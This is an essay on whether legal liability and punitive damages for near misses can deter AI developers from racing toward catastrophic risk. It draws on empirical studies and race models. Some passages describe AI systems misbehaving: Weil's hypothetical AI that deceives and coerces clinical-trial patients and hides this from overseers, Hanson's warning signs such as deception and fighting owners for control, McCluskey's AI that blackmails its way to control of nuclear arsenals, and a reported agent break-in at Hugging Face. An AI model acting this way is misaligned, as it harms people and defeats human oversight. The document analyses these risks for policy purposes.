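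Liability may be working as intended even when a developer that pays for all the harm still chooses the fast path. If the prize is new wealth that nobody would otherwise have created, then under the standard theory the developer should go fast for a prize of more than $200 billion, because the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. But if the winner mostly takes customers or power from a rival that would soon have built much the same thing, society bears the extra risk and gets very little of the benefit. Ordinary damages cover harm to the people a company injures, but not its rivals' losses.

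The example also includes a bet-the-company decision, a choice that could ruin the firm but seems worth the risk because of the possible gain. With a prize of $30 billion, the developer accepts a 5 percent chance of losing its $50 billion for a better chance of winning the prize, even though the prize is smaller than what it already has. The extra 10 percentage points in its chance of winning add $3 billion in expected winnings, while the extra risk of ruin adds only $2 billion in expected losses.

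If a developer will go bankrupt unless it wins the race, it is gambling for resurrection, and the fast path is better for it however small the prize. It keeps its $50 billion only if it wins without causing the harm, and the chance of that is 29.7 percent on the careful path and 38 percent on the fast one.

### What happened when companies had more or less to lose

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas operator to post a bond, an outside guarantee that someone would pay for environmental damage if the operator didn't. Starting in March 2002, each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual license, in a month the state had assigned. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used the change to measure what happened when it became harder for companies to escape liability through bankruptcy.

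Most of these companies were small. In the paper's online appendix, Boomhower counts 8,235 operators that were producing in the six years before the requirement, and 80 percent of them took in less than about $1.05 million a year. The requirement raised the share of operators leaving the industry in a year by five to seven percentage points, from about 10 percent. In the year it took effect, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of operators left, up from 16.5 percent the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7 percent.

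Environmental damage fell as well. Operators leaving the industry abandoned 65 percent fewer unplugged wells per lease. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25 percent. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent, but this figure is the least certain because it compares statewide totals before and after the law. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51 percent.

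Small operators accounted for most of the improvement. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations by large drillers did not change meaningfully. It also reports that the small drillers with the worst records left the market, and that production shifted to larger companies that followed the rules. So the law worked partly by driving out the companies with the least to lose and partly by making the rest more careful.

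The US Supreme Court changed the law in the opposite direction in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Some regional courts had made parent companies pay to clean up insolvent subsidiaries' toxic sites if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court limited this to parents that had operated the polluting facility themselves. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions whose courts already used a narrow rule.

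Akey and Appel studied 6,953 parent companies, and their comparison included plants that belonged to the same parent but were in different regions. They found that the newly protected companies' plants increased their toxic emissions into the ground by 5 to 9 percent over the next five years, and that the increase was about 17 percent for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants in the same regions that had no parent company showed no increase, so another regional change is unlikely to have been the cause.

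Neither output nor employment at the plants changed measurably, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. But the plants cut back by 15 to 17 percent on changes to the production process that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Investors seem to have valued the protection. Around the oral arguments, shares in the parent companies with the most plants in the affected regions gained about 1 percent more than market movements would predict, although they did not gain again when the court announced its decision.

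The increase in emissions came mainly from subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. This fits Jensen and Meckling's account of risk-shifting. But the wider evidence on whether distressed companies take more risk is mixed, and Akey and Appel cite several studies with contrary evidence. A failing company may also pollute more because it has no cash to spend on prevention, not because it is deliberately gambling.

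Limiting managers' personal liability can also lead them to take more risk. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws had limited the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect. The banks they ran borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, but the effects were strongest among those whose liability fell the most, as we would expect if the laws were the cause.

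All three studies suggest that a cap on losses makes people less careful. They are also evidence that liability can work, because Texas operators changed their behavior once somebody could collect from them.

None of the three settings had a prize for finishing first. A Texas driller that cuts corners may save money, but it doesn't gain control of the oil industry. The studies support the claim that a cap on losses weakens deterrence, but they don't show what a company does when the prize exceeds everything it could be made to pay.

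The percentages don't transfer to AI either. The typical Texas operator was thousands of times smaller than a leading AI developer, and most of the harm in that study and in Akey and Appel's came from everyday operations. A company that pollutes every day can learn what its pollution costs, but a developer facing a 1 percent chance of catastrophe has no such experience. It may convince itself that the chance is zero, and then no award of any size would deter it.

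### How much AI companies have to lose

A big company can also be judgment-proof if the harm is big enough. Akey and Appel describe environmental claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of its claims.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Some technology companies could pay for damage on Katrina's scale, but no company could pay for a pandemic.

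In the careful-versus-fast example, the developer does better by going fast once the prize exceeds 40 percent of what it could lose. A company with $50 billion to lose would go fast for a prize above $20 billion, while one with $300 billion to lose would need a prize above $120 billion. Once a company can pay the full $500 billion award, the threshold stays at $200 billion however much wealthier the company becomes, unless the award also grows.

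Alphabet and Microsoft had profitable businesses before the AI race began and could keep running them if they lost it. They would therefore probably respond to a threat of damages that a start-up would ignore, at least if the gain from winning is not too large. This is a serious objection to treating all AI developers as judgment-proof, at least for accidents costing tens of billions of dollars.

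Wealth that a company would still have if it lost the race is a much stronger deterrent than the prize, because an accident puts all of that wealth at risk whether or not the company wins. If investors value a start-up at $1 trillion mainly because they expect it to win, most of that $1 trillion is the prize itself, which does little to deter the company, as the third row of the table shows. The start-up's valuation can therefore make it look as able to pay damages as a company that already has $1 trillion.

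The amount shareholders lose in a disaster can also differ from the amount victims collect. If a company's share price collapses after an accident, its shareholders may lose hundreds of billions of dollars that never reach the victims. Deterrence depends on the shareholders' loss, including the future profits that Trout says the usual model leaves out.

Debt reduces the amount that shareholders have at risk. If a company has $300 billion in assets and $200 billion in debt, its shareholders can lose only $100 billion, and in the example they would prefer the fast path for a prize above $40 billion. Debt can also leave less for the victims, because a lender whose loan is secured on a data center is generally paid from the sale of that data center before accident victims are.

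Heavy capital spending can have a similar effect even without debt, because it turns cash into buildings and chips. Meta's planned $600 billion of spending will buy valuable assets, but a disaster that turned customers or governments against AI would make those assets worth less just when victims were seeking damages.

Companies can also shift the risk to someone who cannot pay damages. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas companies often transfer wells that bring in little revenue, and that these wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenues. Transferred wells keep producing similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged. The data came from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026).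 The transfers may also save costs, so avoiding liability may not be the only motive.

Subsidiaries offer another way to do this. After *Bestfoods*, the share of subsidiaries with high-risk credit scores rose by about a percentage point, from an average of 4.3 percent. Akey and Appel suggest that parent companies may have had less reason to keep their subsidiaries well funded. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research in which each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is a correlation, and companies with dirtier operations may choose more complicated structures.

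An AI company could do something similar by developing its riskiest systems in a thinly funded subsidiary, or by leaving a start-up to deploy them. This would be harder than selling an old well, because a company that wants to win the race needs to keep control of its best model. Courts might also hold the parent responsible if it ran the project itself, as they still can after *Bestfoods*. But the threat of damages deters a company as wealthy as Alphabet only to the extent that its managers expect the company itself to pay.

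### Managers and shareholders may want different things

So far we have assumed that the developer cares only about average outcomes. Most managers are more cautious about ruin, since in a bankruptcy they could lose their jobs, their reputations and much of their savings at once. Shavell's model allows for people who dislike risk, and suggests that under strict liability such an injurer would take more care than is best for society if it could pay for the whole harm.

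Caution of this kind can outweigh a modest prize but not an enormous one. Suppose the managers of the company with $50 billion treat every dollar of loss as if it were two. They will then choose the fast path only if the prize is above $40 billion, rather than $20 billion. If the prize were $1 trillion, they would stay on the careful path only if they treated every dollar of loss as if it were at least $50.

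Executive pay can also cancel out a manager's caution. An executive paid in stock options gains when the share price soars but loses no more in a bankruptcy than if the price had merely fallen below the level at which the options are worth using. Akey and Appel found that the extra pollution after *Bestfoods* came from companies whose executives' pay was more sensitive to swings in the share price. AI companies that pay their leaders largely in options may have weakened those leaders' fear of ruin in the same way. A founder who owns many shares outright has more to lose, but may also be the person most convinced of winning.

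Shareholders have a different reason to object to the fast path. An investor who owns a bit of every large company will lose money if an AI system shuts down the power grid or ruins a bank, even if the developer never pays damages. Limited liability protects that investor from victims' claims, but not from losses on their other shares.

A diversified investor also has less interest in the race. If it holds equal stakes in two rival developers, and first place is valuable mainly because the winner takes the loser's customers, the investor gains little whichever of them wins. The careful path is then better for the investor even if damages are capped. A diversified shareholder with real control over both companies would have a strong reason to slow them down.

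Diversified investors may want more safety, but founders and managers decide when to release a model, and many of them have most of their own wealth in one company. Diversified investors also don't own the Chinese government's projects, and the value of their portfolios doesn't reflect the deaths of people who own no shares. These investors could demand more safety at a company whose founders don't control the votes, but only if they learned of the risk in time.

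### Why other industries do not race to the bottom

Competition to be first is common, but most industries have not abandoned safety because of it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, ask why industries such as pharmaceuticals do not race to the bottom on safety, even though companies benefit from reaching the market sooner. They think the most plausible explanation is that a combination of regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces makes established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures.

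Drug companies are a good counterexample to any claim that competition by itself makes liability useless. A drug company can lose billions of dollars if it conceals a side effect, and it has a brand and other products to protect. In the terms of the example, it may have hundreds of billions to lose, while its gain is limited by the sales of one drug. The fast path doesn't pay for that company, and liability may be part of the reason.

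But we can't tell from the comparison how much liability contributes. A drug company in the United States generally needs government approval before it can sell a new medicine, so skipping the safety trials would not get it to market first. If AI companies need a similar rule to make them careful, the example of the pharmaceutical industry supports regulation at least as much as it supports damages.

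Askell and colleagues think the existing incentives are weaker for AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They also acknowledge the judgment-proof problem.

They also question whether the race has a single finish line. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and sometimes they do better. If AI development is a series of contests for a temporary lead, each contest has a smaller prize. The developer with $50 billion will choose the careful path in any contest worth less than $20 billion, and if it wins and keeps its profits, it will have more to lose in the next one.

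Liability is therefore most likely to work in a race with many rounds, moderate prizes and accidents that a company can pay for. Askell and colleagues expect it to be much less effective if AI progress comes in a sudden leap, because one company could then gain a huge advantage before the law adapted, or cause a catastrophe after which nobody could enforce a judgment.

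## What happens to liability when a catastrophe leaves no one able to collect?

When an accident bankrupts a company, its victims can still sue for what is left, but the worst AI accidents might leave nothing to collect. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could feasibly compensate the victims (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*). If so, ordinary damages don't address most of that harm, even if they work well for smaller accidents.

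Victims might be unable to collect for three reasons. The award may bankrupt the developer. The catastrophe may have killed the victims or stopped the courts from working. Or the developer may have won the race and become too powerful for a court to force it to pay, perhaps before the case was over.

Liability still deters a developer somewhat when damages would bankrupt it, because it could lose everything it owns. If a developer with $300 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with damages beyond that amount, its expected damages are $30 million if the courts survive and zero if they don't. A larger award wouldn't change either figure, and making the developer hold more capital would raise only the first.

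Liability can even favor the more dangerous of two designs. Suppose one design has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and another has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone. The developer would expect to pay $100 million in damages for the first design and nothing for the second, because no one would be left to sue. A developer that considered only its liability would therefore choose the second.

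Tan argues that liability can still deter disasters that would leave nobody able to enforce it. Survivable and unsurvivable disasters come from the same failure, and a developer about to deploy a system can't tell which kind it risks. If it holds back for fear of paying for the survivable kind, it avoids both. But the developer's incentive is only as large as its expected damages for survivable disasters. If those come to $100 million, it won't spend $200 million on fixing the flaw, even if the flaw could also kill everyone.

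### A winner beyond the reach of courts

Courts depend on others to enforce their judgments, such as banks that hand over money and officers who seize property. A company with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay, but only if it were stronger than the state, and no company is close to that today.

Lawmakers or judges could also protect a winner from liability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, notes that Congress shielded gun makers in 2005 from lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, and that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of nuclear power plants. A government that considered its leading AI company essential to national security might do the same for it. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges sometimes limit a company's liability for large-scale harm because "enormous" liability seems unfair or bad for society.

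If the government took over the company, sovereign immunity would generally protect it from lawsuits. Weil adds that officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones, so liability might not deter even a government that allowed itself to be sued. Victims of a foreign developer could win in court and still collect nothing if the developer had few assets in their country.

Court cases can also take several years or even decades from filing to final judgment, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues. If Amodei's one-to-two-year forecast at Davos was right, a lawsuit filed now could outlast the race. By then, a loser might have gone bankrupt, and a winner might have used the time to put itself beyond the courts' reach. If the winner still obeyed the courts, the delay would not matter much, since it would have more money to pay with.

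A developer that expects to escape liability by winning has an extra reason to hurry. In the earlier example of a careful path and a fast one, a developer with $50 billion did better by going fast if the prize exceeded $20 billion. If winners never pay damages, that developer pays only when it causes the accident and loses the race. Its expected damages are then $0.35 billion on the careful path and $1.5 billion on the fast one, and it does better by going fast if the prize exceeds $11.5 billion.

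### Would the fear of death be enough?

In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil argued that developers' fear of dying in a catastrophe does not make liability unnecessary. Destroying the world would be bad for the developer, he said, but far worse for everyone else. He gave the example of a developer with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion.

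Filan mentioned that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. That makes the eight billion people now alive worth $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all has an expected cost of $80 billion. The gamble is therefore bad for the world, since the developer expects to make only $50 billion. But the developer's own life accounts for just $10 of that cost. Even if the developer valued its own life and those of a hundred friends and relatives at $10 billion each, the expected cost of losing them would be only about $1 million.

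Fear of death restrains people much more when the risk is high. Filan pointed out that many people put the chance of doom from AI above 10 percent, although not from any single system. A leader who saw a 10 percent chance of dying might well stop for selfish reasons. At 1 in 1,000, the same leader might go ahead, since some mountaineers accept a similar risk for much less than $1 trillion. For everyone else, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths.

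Leaders may also underestimate the risk. In a LessWrong post called *Foom Liability* ("foom" is slang for AI improving itself extremely fast), Peter McCluskey worries more about overconfident companies than about DeepMind training a system it believes has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. A company that is sure its system is safe won't fear extinction or a lawsuit over it, but McCluskey thinks it might still respond to expected penalties for medium-sized accidents.

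### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. Developers would pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident occurred, while courts could still enforce payment.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The developer was lucky that the system's behavior came to light after relatively little harm, because the system could have hidden it until it was able to do more damage. If a court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the hundred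 patients, that would give each one $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed something similar in a blog post, also called *Foom Liability*. He listed eight warning signs, such as deceiving people, fighting the owners for control and stealing property. Damages would be (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims, N is the number of signs that contributed to it, and lawmakers choose M and F. If M and H are both $10 million and F is 4, an accident with three signs would cost the developer $1.28 billion, and one with all eight would cost about $1.3 trillion.

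Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told Filan that Hanson's formula seemed fairly arbitrary. It gives every sign the same weight, and many of the signs are matters of degree. Weil prefers to estimate the risk itself, even if that is harder.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his own formula for the punitive damages S that one victim receives:

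S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

Here N is the expected cost of the catastrophes that nobody could pay for, CP is the harm to this victim, and CT is the total expected harm of the kind the developer could pay for. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve such injuries also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average EP over all injuries, so the injuries most closely related to the catastrophe carry the most damages.

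The clinical trial example leaves out the chance that the near miss would happen at all. If the developer had a 1 in 100 chance of harming those patients, a $2 billion award would add $20 million to its expected damages. To add the full $2 billion, the award would have to be $200 billion. Weil's formula gives $200 billion if CT is the harm the developer should have expected beforehand. But he also suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would reduce the award to $2 billion.

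### How large a catastrophe can near misses cover?

The right award is therefore the expected cost of the catastrophe divided by the chance of a near miss. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $1 billion, and a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss. The award must then be $100 billion. A few of the largest technology companies could pay that. But if the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, its expected cost is $100 billion and the award must be $10 trillion, which no company could pay.

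Punitive damages for near misses also have a limit, which Weil acknowledges in *Your AI Breaks It?* If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest award that a developer and its insurers could pay. With only 10 near misses, that falls to 10 times, which Weil doubts would be enough to deter the most extreme risks.

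| Near misses per catastrophe | Largest catastrophe covered if the developer can pay $10 billion | If it can pay $300 billion | If it can pay $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 billion | $3 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 100 | $1 trillion | $30 trillion | $100 trillion |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion | $300 trillion | $1,000 trillion |

Weil told Filan that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, although he assumed in his paper that $1 trillion was insurable. Even $1 trillion is far less than the $80,000 trillion that killing everyone would cost if each life were valued as American regulators value it. Damages for near misses could therefore cover a pandemic-scale disaster if there were enough of these warnings, but they could not make a developer bear the full cost of risking extinction.

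Insurance for AI harm is also becoming harder to buy. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Those policies mostly protect ordinary businesses, but insurers who won't cover AI-related damage for them seem unlikely to sell an AI developer $1 trillion of coverage.

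An award too large to pay still deters developers somewhat. In the $1,000 trillion example, a developer with $300 billion and a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss expects to lose $3 billion. That is 3 percent of the expected cost of the catastrophe, but a hundred times the $30 million it would expect to pay if victims could sue only after the catastrophe. McCluskey guesses that liability would give developers a tenth of the ideal incentive.

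### Dangers that give no warning

The proposal depends on dangerous systems failing in small ways first. Filan suggested to Weil that a very capable AI might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that a system might try to take over and fail, or might pursue one narrow goal even if that meant getting caught. But he called the lack of warnings "a real concern" and said he didn't know how likely the different kinds of harm were.

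The near misses don't have to happen, because the prospect of paying for them deters developers. If every company took enough care to avoid damages awards, there might never be a case. But Filan thought ten cases would be much better than one, since juries vary and some victims never sue.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that today's systems do give warnings, but it might be hard to win large punitive damages for an incident like that. Under Weil's formula, a developer pays for the risk of the system it deployed, as a reasonable person would have judged it at the time. After the break-in, Amodei was worried about a later, more capable system. If the first system was too weak to cause a catastrophe, the award should be small, even if the incident was a clear warning about its successors.

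Some near misses have no victim who could sue. McCluskey imagines an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals but is shut down before it clearly harms anyone innocent. He thinks a penalty of very roughly $10 billion would be about right. A commenter on his post objected that liability is for harms, not risks. Another replied that the proposal covers only accidents that do cause some harm. That makes the proposal consistent with ordinary law, but a developer would then pay nothing for a near miss that harmed no one.

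A developer might also eliminate small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, it could train a system to stop telling the clumsy lies that people catch, while leaving the system's goals unchanged. Weil told Filan that he worried about this, and his formula is meant to prevent it by basing punitive damages on the risk of catastrophe and spreading them over whatever smaller harm remains. A developer that halves the small harm should face awards twice as large, and so save nothing unless it eliminates that harm altogether.

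But this works only if the developer can pay the larger awards. Suppose the developer of the system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe cuts the chance of a near miss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The right award rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the developer has $300 billion, its expected punitive damages fall from $1 billion to $300 million, even though a catastrophe is just as likely. Hiding the problem saves the developer $700 million in expected damages, even if some small accidents still happen.

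Weil doesn't see strong reasons to expect that warnings will be lacking or that fixes will help only with small harms. He thinks either failure is possible, though, and might call for other policies, such as requiring developers to get approval before they release a system.

### Can a court price a 1 in 10,000 chance?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four criticisms of near-miss damages. They would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and may violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Small harms that go along with catastrophic risks may be hard to find. Courts would estimate those risks ad hoc, without using all the available information. The awards would be so unpredictable that a company might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Trout would rather have the government charge developers for the risk in advance.

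Weil replies that everyone has trouble with these estimates. A regulator deciding how strict to be also has to judge how likely a catastrophe is, before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how one system failed, and can hear experts from both sides. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that judges and juries with no expertise would end up writing the first real AI safety standards. But under strict liability, they would have to put a price on the risk without deciding what the developer should have done about it.

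Weil also told Filan that juries don't have to be accurate, because if their errors go equally in both directions, the developer still pays the right amount on average. That is true only if the developer can pay every award. Suppose the right award is $100 billion, the developer has exactly that much, and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $190 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer will pay either $10 billion or $100 billion, an average of $55 billion. The less predictable the juries are, the less such a developer expects to pay. Trout's complaint about unpredictable awards is therefore most serious for the largest risks, which are the ones the proposal is meant to address.

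Near-miss damages have a psychological advantage. Trout cites research in which people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and managers share many of the same biases. A manager who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe might pay attention to a 1 in 100 chance of losing $100 billion.

American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could rarely prove. Courts have also been reluctant to allow punitive damages that are a large multiple of the victim's loss, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the patients would get $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion, and a $100 billion award would require a near miss that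 caused $11 billion of harm.

Weil doesn't expect judges to change these rules on their own. He told Filan that Shavell and fellow economist Mitchell Polinsky, who had more prestige than he did, had made a similar case for basing punitive damages on deterrence, and that the courts hadn't followed their advice. He would rather legislatures act. A state could drop the malice requirement by statute, and a law that warned companies in advance might also satisfy some of the Supreme Court's concerns about fairness.

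A statute could also set liability rules sooner than courts can. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil says that courts can't announce their policies beforehand and have to wait for cases. If AI advances quickly, developers may make the most important decisions before a court has ruled on the first serious accident. A law passed in time could make developers expect from the start that they will have to pay for harm.

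### Can the prize outweigh near-miss damages?

Even perfect near-miss damages would charge a developer only for the risk of its own systems. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, which pressures OpenAI to hurry and release something harmful. He thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for the harm. More generally, liability can't make a leading company pay for speeding up its rivals. This would matter less if every rival paid for the risks it took, because OpenAI would then have its own reason to resist the pressure. But it matters a lot if some rivals have little money or are outside the court's jurisdiction.

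The prize can also outweigh near-miss damages. In the earlier safety-test example, delay lowered the developer's chance of winning by one percentage point, an expected loss of $10 billion for a $1 trillion prize. Suppose the delay would also halve both the 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe and the 1 in 100 chance of a near miss. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the near-miss award is $100 billion, and delay saves the developer $500 million in expected punitive damages. If the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, a near miss would take all of the developer's $300 billion, and delay saves it $1.5 billion in expected damages. Both savings are less than the $10 billion expected loss from delay, so the developer does better by racing.

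Near-miss damages still help when the prize, meaning the extra value of finishing first rather than second, is smaller. Without them, this developer would wait only if the prize were less than $1.5 billion, even if the courts survived the catastrophe. With them, it would wait even if the prize were as large as $50 billion when the possible catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, or $150 billion when it would cost $1,000 trillion. Assuming that countries have agreed to impose this kind of liability, McCluskey gives a 20 percent chance that many companies would still go ahead because of AI's benefits, whatever their insurance costs.

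The developer has more to fear if near misses are common. If the chance of one were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the right award for the $1,000 trillion catastrophe would be $1 trillion. The developer could still lose only $300 billion, but the delay would save it $15 billion in expected damages, more than the $10 billion it would cost in expected winnings.

A judgment that arrived during the race could also deprive the developer of the prize. If the developer had a 40 percent chance of winning and a near miss bankrupted it, it would lose that chance along with its $300 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 10 and delay halves it, the risk of bankruptcy falls by five percentage points. That adds two percentage points to the developer's chance of winning, while the lost time subtracts only one. The developer should then wait however large the prize is, because rushing makes it less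 likely to win. But the court would have to collect before the race was over and be willing to bankrupt one of the country's leading AI companies over a catastrophe that never happened.

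## Does a disaster that would hit every rival restrain any of them?

Even if no court could collect damages after a catastrophe, a developer might still be careful because it wants to avoid one. This depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". If the AI fails, every team gets 0, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

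If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is total safety. The number of teams is n, the highest capability a team can have is μ, and the enmity between teams is e. A higher μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more and a team gains less by reducing safety. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80 percent of the time.

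Knowing more about rivals can increase the risk of disaster. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from a half to two thirds, because the leading team takes big risks whenever its rival is close behind.

Even so, fear of disaster restrains these teams, and a worse disaster restrains them more. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes e as a comparison between losing to a rival and suffering a disaster. If winning is worth $100 billion and a team gets nothing after either a loss or a disaster, e is 1. If a disaster would instead cost each team $1 trillion, e falls to 100/1,100, or about 0.09, and the two teams take every precaution.

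### Why the shared loss can cancel out

Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in a paper posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose how careful to be, while Tan's players choose whether to deploy AGI before their rival does. Tan has the United States and China in mind, but the same reasoning could apply to two companies.

In Tan's model, the value of a working AGI, V, changes unpredictably over time. The probability that the AGI is safe, π, rises the longer the players wait, because they use the time for safety research. The player that deploys first is the leader. It pays an investment cost, I, and if the AGI is safe, it gets everything except the second-place share, S, which goes to the follower. If the AGI is unsafe, both players suffer a loss of D. Their expected payoffs are:

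Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to go first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the same expected disaster loss, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when we compare them. A player therefore deploys once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), regardless of the size of the disaster.

Suppose the AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, the investment costs $10 billion, a disaster would cost each player $1 trillion, and second place is worth nothing. If a safe AGI would be worth $50 billion, the leader expects to gain $45 billion from it, lose $100 billion from a possible disaster and spend $10 billion, for a net loss of $65 billion. The follower expects to lose $100 billion from the same possible disaster. Going first is a bad investment, but it is $35 billion better than going second. If the disaster were twice as costly, both players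 would be $100 billion worse off and going first would still be $35 billion better.

Economists call this preemption, which means moving early only to stop a rival from moving first. The method of comparing the two payoffs goes back to *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), which showed that when two firms compete, the threat of preemption leaves the leader no better off than the follower.

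Tan compares the value at which players would deploy with two other thresholds: the value at which deploying leaves the leader better off than if nobody deployed, and the value at which the two players' combined gains exceed their combined losses.

| Threshold | Formula if second place is worth nothing | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive: going first beats going second | I/π | $11.1 billion |
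| Privately worthwhile: the leader expects a profit | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | $122.2 billion |
| Socially worthwhile: the two players together expect a profit | (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π | $233.3 billion |

Between $11.1 billion and $122.2 billion, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The width of this range is the private threshold minus the preemptive threshold, or $111.1 billion here (the revised paper reverses the subtraction). A costlier disaster widens it. Between $122.2 billion and $233.3 billion, the leader expects a profit, but the follower expects to lose more than the leader gains.

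*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that rational firms may race at a loss once the market is larger than a critical size.

Tan's thresholds leave out the benefit of waiting to learn more, because none of the three formulas depends on how uncertain V is. In the investment theory Tan starts from, uncertainty is a reason to delay, since a company that waits can find out whether the investment is worth making. A developer with no rivals would normally wait until V was well above $122.2 billion, so the suicide region may be wider than Tan calculates.

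### The developer that thinks it is safer

The losses no longer cancel if a developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it believes its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85 percent chance. It expects to lose $100 billion from a disaster if it goes first and $150 billion if its rival does. That is a $50 billion reason to go first, on top of any profit. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it lowers the preemptive threshold to

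(I − D(π_self − π_rival))/π_self

which is minus $44 billion in the example. The developer would deploy even if its AGI would never earn anything. A difference of just one percentage point would bring the threshold down to zero.

The premium grows with the size of the disaster, so Tan concludes that the people most worried about a catastrophe may race the hardest. The founders of the leading AI companies have tended to trust themselves more than one another, so they would all have this incentive to race.

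The same formula can also favor restraint. A developer that thinks its rival's system has a 95 percent chance of being safe would go first only if V exceeded $66.7 billion.

### Would the rival really deploy?

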